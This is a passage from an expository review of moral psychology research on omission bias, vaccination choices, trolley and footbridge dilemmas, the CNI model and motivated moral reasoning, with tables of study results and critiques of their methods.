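| Vaccine deaths per 100,000 | Average flu deaths needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,584 | 258 |
| 100 | 4,316 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 10,693 | 11 |

Ritov and Baron call this "an immense omission bias", but the numbers are hard to take literally. A limit of 5.5 deaths against 10 implies that a death the parent causes counts for about 1.8 ordinary deaths. If people applied a fixed weight, the ratio would stay near 1.8 in every row, but it starts at 258 and falls as the vaccine gets more dangerous. A few people who wrote very large numbers could have pushed the averages up. Either way, the wording of the question affects the measured size of the bias so strongly that neither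 1.8 nor 258 can serve as an estimate of how much worse people consider a death caused by action.

Ritov and Baron found another result in several experiments, which makes it more reliable. When they told people that only some children were susceptible to the vaccine and that no available test could identify them, the average limit dropped from 5.5 to about 4.4, even though the overall risk was the same. When they instead said that only some children were susceptible to the flu, the limit didn't change. Neither fact helps anyone choose the option with fewer deaths. Ritov and Baron suggest that missing information makes people feel more responsible for a bad result, but only when they caused it by acting.

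### The dispute over the vaccine studies

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, tested their doubts about the vaccine studies by asking 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate, although a general preference for inaction should have led most of them to refuse. In two further experiments, Connolly and Reb identified problems with the earlier measures that could have made most people appear to oppose vaccination. Jamison and colleagues collect related criticisms, namely that people find it hard to trade one probability against another and that a risk of death may trigger fixed beliefs that rule out any trade.

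Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new data in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. They again found omission bias, using methods they considered appropriate. They acknowledged that people differ a good deal and that some have an *action bias*, a preference for harm by action, but they thought omission bias was a reason for concern even if only a substantial minority had it. This is plausible for vaccination, since a minority who refuse it can keep a disease circulating.

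The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Connolly and Reb argue that most people are not reluctant to vaccinate, and Ritov and Baron had already granted this in 1990. Even if 13% of people would refuse a vaccine when refusing is riskier, a clear majority could still vaccinate when the risks are equal. The two sides mainly disagree about what makes the minority reluctant. Connolly and Reb found that choices followed the regret people expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few people mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices.

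Evidence from actual parents gives limited support to a link between omission bias and vaccine refusal. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who had not vaccinated showed more omission bias than those who had, even when their beliefs about the risks were the same. But readers of such a magazine are an unusual group, and parents who have already refused a vaccine have a motive to adopt principles that justify the refusal.

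### Harm that takes a detour

Baron and Ritov concluded from their 2004 data that omission bias depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether they act at all. Royzman and Baron had compared direct and indirect harm in 2002, using stories in which both options are acts. In one, an official who controls the waiting list for liver transplants wants to keep a former alcoholic from getting the next liver, which would break the rules. He can lower the man's score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20, and the man loses the liver either way.

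Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated this with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. In Hong Kong, the share who thought it worse to lower the man's score exceeded the share who thought it worse to raise the others' by 33 percentage points, compared with 15 points among the Americans. In a second story, a zoo has a parasite, and a keeper either poisons the animals that carry it or poisons the parasite with something that also wipes out five species. Five species die out either way, but more people thought poisoning the animals was worse, by 33 points in Hong Kong and 26 among the Americans. The effects were smaller than in the original study, but the Hong Kong students had been studying this kind of bias in class, which should have made them less likely to show it.

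These results limit what a paired-frame test can find, because reversing the default does not affect a preference for harming someone indirectly rather than directly. They also provide no evidence about reversals, because the outcomes are again equal.

Ziano and colleagues report that Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles: people judge harm by action more severely than harm by omission (the action principle), harm used as a means more severely than harm that is a side effect (the intention principle), and harm that involves touching the victim more severely than harm that doesn't (the contact principle). *The omission strategy* describes one of Cushman and colleagues' comparisons, in which people thought that poisoning someone was a greater wrong than withholding the antidote from someone already poisoned.

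People can explain the distinction between acts and omissions more easily than the one between direct and indirect harm. When Spranca and colleagues asked for written reasons across seven stories, subjects cited the difference between acts and omissions more often than any other reason. They did so in 49 of the 193 comparisons where they had judged one ending worse, as predicted. Ziano and colleagues report that participants in a study by Hauser, Cushman and others (2007) could not readily explain why they preferred indirect harm. In Royzman and Baron's study, people could pick reasons from a list. About 15% of answers called the direct option worse because it was more direct, while 17% agreed that it was more direct but denied that this made it worse. A defender of constraints can point out that people state the action principle and stand by it, as they would a rule they hold. That claim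 is harder to make for the preference for indirect harm, which many people can't explain and some reject when a researcher suggests it.

### Why people judge the act more harshly

Many subjects justify the distinction by saying that omissions don't *cause* anything. Of the 26 people who judged John more harshly for speaking and gave clear answers about causes, 22 said that he played a bigger causal role when he spoke and that this justified their ratings. We can't tell from this correlation which judgment came first, since people may decide whom to blame and then call that person the cause.

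A story about a soldier who wants to miss a radio message shows more clearly what people mean by "cause". In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he is blocking a working antenna and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 people thought blocking the antenna was worse, and nobody thought the opposite. Without him, the message would still have been lost in the first ending but received in the second. So people seem to consider what would have happened if the agent hadn't been there. Spranca and colleagues object that the agent is in fact there and knows what will happen.

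Jamison and colleagues tried to measure causation directly and found that people rated acts as more causal than omissions, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they asked whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan", which is about foresight.

Inferred intention probably explains part of the effect when people read only one ending. It can't explain all of it, since 12 of 35 people in the equal-intention experiment still judged at least one act more harshly. It also explains little in the medical case, where the subjects imagined themselves as the decision maker and had nobody else's motives to guess.

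Regret is a more natural explanation for choices than for judgments of other people. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) described a decision about changing a factory's production process. People thought better of changing it than of leaving it alone, until the decision maker learned that the forgone option would have turned out better still. Then they thought worse of the change. In a vaccine version, people accepted less risk when they expected to find out what happened to the child. Jamison and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with participants thinking that the silent John and the silent Ellen regretted their behaviour *more*. But this isn't a fair test of the regret explanation, because a person who harms someone on purpose may feel no remorse, and that has little to do with a parent's fear of regretting a vaccine.

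Fear of regret can explain why a parent refuses a vaccine, but it doesn't justify the refusal. Ritov and Baron argue that appealing to regret is a kind of selfishness, because the parent will feel the regret but the child bears the risk. *The omission strategy* offers a different account, in which people avoid harmful acts because other people condemn them. This fits one student's explanation to Ritov and Baron, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine". It also fits a more recent survey, *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, in which parents with a stronger omission bias expected to be more to blame for side effects and gave vaccination a lower priority.

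Feldman and colleagues prefer an explanation based on what people consider normal. They build on norm theory, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's idea that abnormal events provoke stronger reactions because a normal alternative comes easily to mind. A driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar route seems to have more to regret than one who has it on his usual route. Where harm is possible, doing nothing is usually normal. If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink or reverse when people expect action, and there is some evidence that it does. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people favoured action when the decision maker was responsible for those affected. Norms might also explain Connolly and Reb's majority, since most parents vaccinate. But in 2004 Baron and Ritov measured a bias towards the normal option and found it too small to explain omission bias.

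Norm theory also predicts that acts should get extra credit as well as extra blame. Baron and Ritov found some support for this in *Reference points and omission bias*. People always judged an act that led to the worse result more harshly than an omission that did, but the difference shrank or reversed when the result was the better one. In the train story, ten people ranked switching the train towards two workers above leaving it heading towards two, as the theory predicts, but nine ranked it below. Those nine thought it worse for Sam to touch the switch whichever way he sent the train, which stronger reactions to unusual acts can't explain.

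## Harming one to save several: vignette experiments

In the train story by Spranca and colleagues, almost nobody thought it better to leave the larger group of workers at risk. Many more people refuse to save the larger group when doing so requires something more brutal than pulling a switch. To find out what people object to, psychologists write sacrificial dilemmas that keep the numbers the same, usually five lives against one, and vary how the one person dies.

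### The switch, the loop and the footbridge

Many of these experiments use trolley cases from Thomson. In the *switch* case, a bystander can pull a switch to turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, whose death is a side effect. In the *loop* case, the bystander also pulls a switch, but the trolley would still reach the five if the one worker's body didn't stop it, so his death is a means of saving them. In the *footbridge* case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, which both uses him as a means and applies physical force to him.

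*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people, collected through the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors saw the three cases in random order, with the two possible outcomes pictured side by side, and chose what the bystander should do.

| Case | Does the plan need the victim's body? | Does the bystander push him? | Chose to sacrifice him (average of 42 countries) |
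|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Yes | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% |

The order was the same in every country. Visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not describe whole populations. But the order also appears in other samples. In Many Labs 2, an earlier project, people favoured the sacrifice more in the switch case than in the loop case in 17 of 19 countries, although the difference was statistically significant in only 11. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reports that Bago and colleagues found more support for the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case in all 45 countries they studied. *Small-scale utilitarianism* describes high acceptance of sacrificing one person among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so this willingness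 is not confined to people who fill in online surveys.

Countries differ much more in their level of support than in how they order the three cases. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice the one person in countries where it is easier to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. They suggest this is because an unpopular opinion does more harm where friends are hard to replace, since earlier experiments found that people are less likely to trust someone who endorses the sacrifice. If this is right, some of what researchers record as moral judgment is caution about what other people will think. But the experiments on trust took place in Western countries, and the correlations depend mostly on differences among Asian countries.

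Awad and colleagues also argue that an order found everywhere probably reflects basic mental processes rather than local norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* accepts that the order is universal but notes that Awad and colleagues offer no evidence for this explanation. The order could also be universal because every society taught similar rules about killing.

Support falls 9 points in the loop case, where the victim is used as a means, and another 21 in the footbridge case, where he is also pushed. The push may not explain all of the second drop, because the two cases differ in other ways. The man on the bridge was safe until the bystander involved him, while the worker on the side track was already standing on a trolley line. In the footbridge case, the bystander also creates a new danger instead of diverting an existing one, which is the distinction Thomson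 drew.

A better test of harm as a means keeps the loop and compares two versions. In one, a heavy object behind the worker stops the trolley, so his death is a side effect. In the other, there is no object and his body stops the trolley, so his death is a means. The switch, the track and the death toll are the same in both. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) reports John Mikhail's finding that 52% of people judged it impermissible to turn the trolley when the death was a means, compared with 38% when it was a side effect. So the distinction seems to change the verdict of about one person in seven.

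### What people dislike about the push

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tested features of the footbridge case separately. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one version of a story in which a man named Joe can save five workmen by making another workman fall from a bridge. Joe either pushes him by hand, pushes him with a pole, uses a switch to open a trap door while standing near him, or opens the trap door from a distance. Comparing the hand with the pole isolates touch, and comparing the two trap doors isolates distance. Comparing the pole with the nearby trap door isolates *personal force*, which is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim.

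Neither touch nor distance made a significant difference, but personal force did. People rated using the pole 0.40 standard deviations less acceptable than using the nearby trap door, a difference nearly as large as the average gap that Yeung, Yay and Feldman found between harmful acts and harmful omissions. A second test used a story about an overloaded speedboat, in which someone saves five drowning swimmers by getting rid of a passenger who can't swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible), pushing him by hand averaged 2.28, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he fell off the back 3.3. Force mattered again and touch didn't, but even accelerating averaged below "permissible".

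Greene and colleagues also asked people how Joe's plan would probably turn out in real life. Those who expected it to go worse than the story said gave it lower ratings. They resemble the parent who refuses a vaccine because she distrusts the figures, so their refusals aren't reversals. The effect of personal force remained after adjusting statistically for these doubts, so doubt can't explain all of it. But a researcher who counts everyone who refuses to push as preferring a rule to the better result will count too many people.

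In another experiment, a man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that would save the five. In one version, Joe runs for the switch, collides with the man and knocks him off. In the other, Joe has to push him out of the way to reach the switch. People rated the collision about as acceptable as the loop cases with and without the heavy object. They rated only the deliberate push significantly lower. Greene and colleagues conclude that personal force makes people judge an act more harshly only if the agent also intends the harm.

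The deliberate push is a questionable example of harm as a means, though. Joe needs the man out of the way, but his plan doesn't require the man to fall or be harmed. The experiment shows that people object to a deliberate shove that kills someone, which may not be the same as objecting to a plan that requires harming someone.

The same experiment, unlike Mikhail's, found no significant difference between the loop case and the loop case with the heavy object. With 152 readers for one version and 74 for the other, it could have missed a small effect. Greene and colleagues also reanalysed ratings of 19 stories from the 2006 study by Cushman, Young and Hauser, using the same scale as in the speedboat experiment.

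| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 |

Here harming someone as a means lowered the rating by 0.67 points without personal force and by 1.61 points with it. Each figure averages only three to six stories, which differ in many other ways. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that people object somewhat to harming someone as a means, and much more if the agent also pushes the victim.

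Cushman and Greene (2011) observe that physical force affects people's moral judgments, even though people tend to regard it as morally irrelevant. People would presumably not defend a principle that lets Joe kill a man with a trap door but not with a pole, so a defender of constraints has the same difficulty here as with the preference for indirect harm.

### Offences other than killing

People also distinguish acts from omissions in stories that aren't about death. DeScioli and colleagues tested twelve offences that ranged from littering and cheating in an exam to cannibalism. In their first experiment, 151 students rated each offence twice, once as an act and once as an omission, on a scale from 0 to 100. Stealing $20 received an average rating of 10, and getting the same $20 by omission received 5. Students judged the omission less harshly for all twelve offences, although the gap for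 marijuana could have been due to chance. Among students who rated the acts first, the gap disappeared for four offences.

The researchers then compared offences committed as a means with offences committed as a side effect. In one pair, Tina takes heroin pills to relieve a backache. Tracy wants aspirin for hers, but she can't tell her two aspirin pills from the two heroin pills mixed in with them, so she takes all four. Students judged the side-effect version significantly less wrong for six of the twelve offences, and a larger online sample did so for eight. When the online participants had to say which version was worse, a majority picked the means version for every offence, from 58% for group sex to 92% for polluting the ocean.

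The forced choice had no option for "equally wrong", which could exaggerate the effect. DeScioli and colleagues answer that people who saw no difference would have split evenly. They are right about the direction of the effect, but the choices don't show its size, because someone who sees a tiny difference has to give the same answer as someone who sees a large one. The ratings suggest that for many offences the difference is tiny. Some of the pairs also differ in other ways. For example, Tina wants the heroin and Tracy would rather not have it, so people may think better of Tracy.

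### Allowed, required or forbidden

Most researchers ask whether it is acceptable to switch the trolley. A person who says yes might think that the bystander has to switch it, or that he may do as he likes. To separate these two views, Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, divided 100 Americans recruited online into two groups. They asked one group whether it was morally *acceptable* for the bystander to switch the trolley from five workmen to one, and 70% said it was. They asked the other group whether it was morally *required*, and 36% said it was.

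Anyone who thinks an act is required should also think it is acceptable. So if the two groups had similar opinions, about 36% of people thought John must switch, 34% thought he may do either, and 30% thought he must not switch. "Acceptable but not required" therefore matches the majority answer in each group, but it was probably the view of only about a third of people. With roughly 50 people in each group, each of these shares could easily be off by 10 points.

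The last two shares add up to 64% whose answers imply that John may leave five people to die. Nobody asked them this directly, and some may have taken "required" to mean something stronger than "wrong not to". If they think one death is better than five, the 30% who forbid switching show a reversal, because they approve only the option with the worse result. The 34% are in a milder position because they permit the worse result without insisting on it, as someone might think a rich man may keep his money even though it would do more good elsewhere.

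Sheskin and Baumard tested whether people who deny that John must switch think morality never requires anything. In a version with nobody on the side track, 92% said John was required to switch. So nearly everyone accepts a duty to save five people when saving them harms nobody, but many reject it when saving them kills one.

The results of two further experiments are hard to explain if people only count deaths. When there was one workman on each track, only 28% thought it acceptable for John to switch the trolley, and 22% in a repetition, even though one person dies either way. When the trolley threatened one painting or another, 60% accepted the switch, so people weren't just objecting to pointless interference. And when the trolley was heading for one workman and John could send it towards five, 82% said that switching wasn't acceptable. Many people would therefore let John leave five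 people to die but not send a trolley towards five. This comparison is a paired-frame test, although different people answered each half, and the effect was much larger than in the brain-damage story.

Sheskin and Baumard suggest that people care about fairness more than totals. The workmen on the two tracks are in similar danger, so it may be acceptable to spare the larger group, whereas the man on the footbridge is safe, and pushing him would shift other people's bad luck onto him. This fits the footbridge case well, but it doesn't explain as easily why most people reject switching between one workman and another, since both are on the tracks.

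### When the life-saving option is to do nothing

In the switch, loop and footbridge cases, the bystander can save more lives only by acting, which is the problem Baron and Goodwin identified. A refusal may come from a rule against killing, but *To kill or not to kill*, a review of the tests that researchers use, points out that it may also come from a wish not to get involved.

Approval can also have more than one explanation. People with psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of remorse, approve of sacrificing one person to save several more often than others do. They may care more about the people saved, but it seems likelier that they care less about killing the one. Gawronski and Ng use this example to show that approving a sacrifice is not evidence of concern for the greater good.

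They also describe a footbridge case with the default reversed. A man is about to fall off the bridge, his body will stop the trolley, and a bystander could grab his arm. The five survive if the bystander does nothing. Like the reversed vaccine choice, this case separates two people who would both have refused to push. One who wants to protect the man grabs him, and one who prefers not to act lets him fall.

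Real decisions can also have this form. In 2014 an American doctor, Kent Brantly, caught Ebola in Liberia, and the United States had to decide whether to bring him home for treatment. Doing so might save him, but it might also start an outbreak that killed many more people, so doing nothing was safer for everyone else.

Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, changed the switch case so that standing aside saves the five. A friend is about to divert the trolley towards the one worker, and the participant can stop him. In a second experiment, 100 participants were given stories in which saving a larger group meant sacrificing a member of the protagonist's own family. They favoured the group more often when they only had to stand aside. The friend complicates this result, because interfering means overpowering him and overruling his decision, which people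 may dislike regardless of who dies.

### The CNI model

Bertram Gawronski and colleagues built the *CNI model* to separate answers that follow consequences (C), moral norms (N) or a general preference for inaction (I). Each of their scenarios comes in four versions. In one scenario, you direct a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student who volunteers there has caught a rare, contagious virus. In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but would kill her because she has an immune deficiency. In the other two, the virus will kill her unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, which might spread it. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other. The figures in the last column below are invented to show how the model works.

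| What you could do | Effect of the virus on others | The norm favours | The consequences favour | Would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give her the medicine that kills her | Deaths | Not acting | Acting | 43% |
| Give her the medicine that kills her | Stomach cramps | Not acting | Not acting | 18% |
| Send her home to save her | Stomach cramps | Acting | Acting | 73% |
| Send her home to save her | Deaths | Acting | Not acting | 48% |

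The norm forbids killing the student in the first two rows and requires saving her in the last two. The first and last rows are only roughly a paired-frame test. Protecting everyone else requires an act in the first and inaction in the last, but the medicine is certain to kill her, while sending her home only risks spreading the virus.

The model treats each answer as if it came from up to three steps. With probability C, the person picks the option with the better consequences. If not, with probability N they pick the option the norm favours. If neither step settles the answer, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. Researchers can then estimate C, N and I from the observed percentages.

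1. Changing the consequences from bad to good while keeping the norm the same raises acting from 18% to 43%, and from 48% to 73%. Both increases are 25 points, so C is 0.25.
2. Changing the norm from "don't kill her" to "save her" while keeping the consequences the same raises acting by 30 points. These come from the 75% of answers that C left undecided, so N is 30/75, or 0.40.
3. That leaves 45% of answers. In the second row, where both the consequences and the norm oppose acting, 18% act anyway. So 18 of the remaining 45 act and 27 don't, and I is 27/45, or 0.60. A value above 0.5 means a preference for inaction.

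There are four percentages and only three unknowns, so real data rarely fit the model exactly. A computer finds the values of C, N and I that make the observed answers most likely, and the researchers check how far the model's predictions are from the data. They usually combine answers to many stories, 24 in the original set and 48 in a later one.

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. People with more psychopathic traits tended to be less sensitive to moral norms (N, a correlation of −0.45). They were also slightly less sensitive to consequences (C, −0.15) and had a slightly weaker preference for inaction (I, −0.16). This supports the suspicion that they approve of sacrifices because they care less about killing.

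The studies also offer evidence on whether refusals are hasty reactions that people would drop if they thought harder. Joshua Greene, who led the footbridge experiments, proposed that refusals come from automatic emotion and approval of the sacrifice comes from reasoning about harms and benefits. In the CNI studies, more reflective people had slightly higher C (a correlation of 0.08), as his theory predicts, but also slightly higher N (0.12). Asking people to think about their reasons raised N and had no reliable effect on C. These effects are small, but they don't fit the view that careful thought makes people give up their rules.

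Responses also depend on whether researchers ask "Is this acceptable?" or "Would you do this?" People asked what they would do had lower N, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and higher I, by about 0.44, while C didn't change. In an ordinary trolley story, these differences partly cancel, because a weaker norm favours pushing and a stronger preference for inaction opposes it. The higher I seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, in which the difference between acts and omissions was larger for judgments than for decisions. This may be because they measured how much worse people consider a harmful act than a harmful omission, while I measures whether people hold back even from an act that does little harm and saves a life.

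### Objections to the CNI model

Baron and Goodwin think the CNI model doesn't solve the problem they identified in the standard dilemmas. One of their objections concerns the people who kill the student, or let her die, to prevent stomach cramps. Baron and Goodwin call these answers "perverse" because the norm and the consequences both favour the other option. In the calculation above, the value of I comes entirely from the 18% and the 27%, so the model couldn't estimate I if nobody gave a perverse answer.

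Gawronski and Ng dislike the word "perverse" because it assumes that scientists have better moral opinions than participants do, and they argue that people can have understandable motives for such answers, such as a strong aversion to causing harm or indifference. But they concede the mathematical point. Some perverse answers must also come from people who misread the story or clicked at random, which would push I towards 0.5 whatever people prefer. The retest results are consistent with this. When the same people took the test again a month later, their two scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but at only 0.41 for I.

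Baron and Goodwin also criticised the order of the steps, since nothing in the data shows that consequences come before norms. They claimed that switching the two could reverse the results. Gawronski and Ng reply that this claim came from an analysis of a different model, and that all the original findings held up when Gawronski's group put norms first. Their reply covers comparisons between groups, such as men and women, but doesn't show that C and N can be compared with each other. The invented percentages above give a C of 0.25 and an N of 0.40 if consequences come first, but a C of 0.36 and an N of 0.30 if norms do. A CNI study therefore can't show whether people care more about rules or about results.

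Other critics doubt that a single number can describe both the rule against killing and the duty to save, since most people consider the rule against killing stricter. One team tested this by letting participants skip dilemmas, which made it possible to estimate the two separately. Surprisingly, the duty to save came out stronger. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the answers, because 74% of the skips were on dilemmas where the norm and the consequences conflict. This is plausible, but it means nobody has yet been able to test the single-number assumption in the original version of the task.

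The most important objection for reversals is that participants often disagree with the researchers about which option has the better consequences and which one the norm favours. For example, someone might keep the student in quarantine because they think a hospital director has a duty not to release a deadly virus. The model would count that answer towards C, although it came from a rule. Gawronski and Ng reply that the model describes which answers people give, not what they are thinking. Gawronski's group also checked whether changing the norm or the consequences shifted people's answers in the intended direction. According to *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, it did in five of the six original scenarios. The group now advises researchers to leave out the exception, a story about an abduction.

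This is a good defence of the model as a description of behaviour, but it makes C a poor measure of outcome preferences. A person can keep the student in quarantine without thinking that her death is the better result, and another can send her home while thinking that her death would be better. The standard CNI questions cover only whether an act is acceptable or whether the participant would do it, so the answers don't show which outcome the participant prefers.

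## Experiments that separate the value of an act from the value of its result

A more direct way to learn which outcome people prefer is to ask them. Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative Moral Judgment*, asked separately about an act's results and its acceptability, and the answers differed greatly.

### Three questions about the same stories

Shenhav and Greene showed 48 sacrificial dilemmas to volunteers in a brain scanner. One screen told the story and the next summarized the two options as A and B. The last screen asked one of three questions: which option would produce better results, which the volunteer would feel worse about doing, or which was more morally acceptable. The volunteer had 12 seconds to answer on a four-point scale from "Much more Option A" to "Much more Option B". Each person answered each question for 16 dilemmas, in an order randomized separately for each person.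 Shenhav and Greene analysed the answers of 35 people, after excluding four others.

Participants learned which question they would answer only on the last screen. Someone who expects a question about results might skim the story for the numbers, so hiding the question makes it more likely that everyone read the stories in the same way. Shenhav and Greene then recoded the answers so that every score refers to the option that saves more lives, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

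| Question | Average for the life-saving option | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which produces better results? | 0.91 | 4.1 seconds |
| Which is more morally acceptable? | 0.06 | 4.5 seconds |
| Which feels worse to do? | 0.01 | 5.1 seconds |

The four possible answers were scored −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. An average of 0.91 would result if everyone chose the life-saving option for its results, with about two in five answering "much better" and the rest "somewhat better". The real answers were close to that, since they varied almost entirely between those two choices. The answers about acceptability covered the whole scale and averaged near the middle. So people agreed that the sacrifice gives the better result but were split over whether it is the more acceptable choice.

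No one answered two questions about the same dilemma, though, so this gap describes the group and doesn't show that any one person preferred an act's result while condemning the act. But if 95% of people would say that the sacrifice gives the better result, and 45% would call it the less acceptable option, then at least 40% must hold both views, even if everyone who doubts the result is among the 45%. (These percentages are invented, because Shenhav and Greene report averages.) This argument assumes that people who condemn an act would have rated its results as highly as everyone else did, and there is evidence against that assumption.

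The wording also matters, because "Which is more morally acceptable?" makes people choose on a scale with no midpoint. People who think either option is fine, as about a third seemed to in Sheskin and Baumard's study, have to lean one way, so the split doesn't show how many people would forbid the sacrifice.

Shenhav and Greene also worked out what the acceptability judgments depended on. They compared each person's acceptability rating for a dilemma with other people's average ratings on the other two questions. Acceptability was 0.60 points higher for each additional point that others gave the life-saving option for results, and 0.30 points lower for each additional point they gave it for feeling worse. Using other people's ratings avoids the risk that someone who answers all three questions will try to make the answers agree, but each average came from only about a dozen people.

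The ratings for results hardly differed from one dilemma to the next, so a one-point difference was very large. The figures of 0.60 and 0.30 therefore don't mean that results matter twice as much as feelings. Across the 48 dilemmas, acceptability correlated slightly more closely with feelings (−0.60) than with results (0.52).

The weights also suggest that something neither question measured affected the ratings. At the average ratings, results should add 0.60 × 0.91, or about 0.55, to the acceptability of the sacrifice, and feelings should change it by almost nothing. The actual average was 0.06, about half a point lower. A rule against harming people, which someone might follow without feeling much, could explain the gap. This is only a hint, because the calculation assumes that the same weights would hold if both options had equally good results, and the dilemmas were far from that.

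The brain scans led to a separate dispute. The amygdala, a small region involved in emotional reactions, was more active when volunteers rated the sacrifice as feeling worse or being less acceptable. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead, was more active when people judged acceptability than when they answered either other question. Shenhav and Greene concluded that the amygdala supplies an emotional reaction, and the prefrontal area combines it with an estimate of the results.

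Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, argue that this area does more than combine signals. If that were all it did, they say, damage to it should leave the emotional reaction to determine the verdict, and patients should refuse sacrifices more often than other people do. Instead, they approve of them more often. Hu and Jiang think the area helps to produce the aversion by checking an option against a moral principle. Shenhav and Greene had already suggested another explanation, that the emotional reaction can affect a decision only through this area, while explicit counting of lives can do so without it. The patient evidence is thin in any case. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's theory, describes one such study with six patients. Despite disagreeing about the anatomy, both sides accept that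 people don't judge the acceptability of an act by its results alone.

In *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas* (2015), Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues had 28 participants rate deeds such as torturing a terrorist or forcibly removing a child's organs, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Participants rated the deeds on an emotional scale (appealing to appalling), a utilitarian scale (beneficial to costly) and an overall scale (appropriate to inappropriate). They then judged dilemmas that combined the deeds, such as an evil act that leads to a greater good. The emotional and utilitarian ratings correlated with activity in different parts of the brain, and the overall judgment with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Hutcherson and colleagues infer that people make the two appraisals independently and at the same time, and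 then combine them.

This removes the main weakness of the earlier experiment, because each person's ratings can be compared with their own verdict. But rating a deed as "costly" is not the same as ranking two outcomes. Someone who calls torture extremely costly may be predicting its effects or simply condemning it, and the rating doesn't show which.

### When condemning an act changes what people expect from it

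The three-question experiment assumes that people can condemn an act and still see its results clearly. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found that many people don't. In the footbridge case, people who thought pushing the man was inherently immoral also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more.

Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto then surveyed more than 1,500 people about four policies: the death penalty, stem cell research on embryos, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe the survey in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Participants first said how wrong each policy was regardless of its consequences. Then they answered factual questions, such as whether the death penalty deters crime and how often courts convict innocent people. On all four issues, the more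 immoral people thought the policy was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more harm they expected from it. The link was stronger among people with firmer moral convictions, people who said they knew the subject well and political conservatives.

These people may have judged the policies by their consequences all along. Someone who thinks the death penalty kills innocent people and deters nobody has good reason to call it immoral, and may be unable to set those beliefs aside when asked to in a survey. So Liu and Ditto changed people's moral views and measured how their factual beliefs changed. Participants read an essay arguing either that the death penalty is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other effect. People who read the essay against the death penalty came to think that it was more immoral, prevented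 less crime and killed more innocent people. Those who read the other essay moved the opposite way in both their moral and factual beliefs.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected, and an essay on the wrongness of execution could remind a reader of wrongful convictions without mentioning them. But other researchers have found the same effect. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck ran a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans and found that moral values influenced beliefs about facts in a way that depended on political leanings. Offering people money to distort their beliefs had no such effect, so they don't seem to do this deliberately for money.

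People may not regard this as a mistake. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, participants thought moral considerations could justify believing something the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call inventing factual support for a moral verdict "factualization", and use it to explain why American conservatives and liberals disagree about facts.

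This complicates the example of the three parents who refuse a vaccine. The parent who thinks it kills 12 children may have first objected to causing a death and only then settled on the number 12. In that case she began with a reversal, which can't be seen from her later belief. Better data might not persuade her, since the data weren't why she refused.

Researchers can therefore miscount in both directions. Suppose 100 people refuse to push the man off the footbridge. Thirty of them doubted from the start that he would stop the trolley. The other 70 thought pushing would save more lives but put their objection to the act ahead of that result, so the correct count of reversals is 70. Since refusing, 25 of those 70 have talked themselves into the same doubt. A researcher who treats every refusal as a reversal counts 100, and one who counts only the refusers who still expect pushing to save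 more lives finds 45.

The same problem affects statistical adjustments. Greene and colleagues adjusted for people's doubts about Joe's plan to stop the trolley, to remove the effect of those doubts on the verdict. If some of the doubts came from the verdict, the adjustment also removed part of the effect of personal force, which could then be larger than they estimated.

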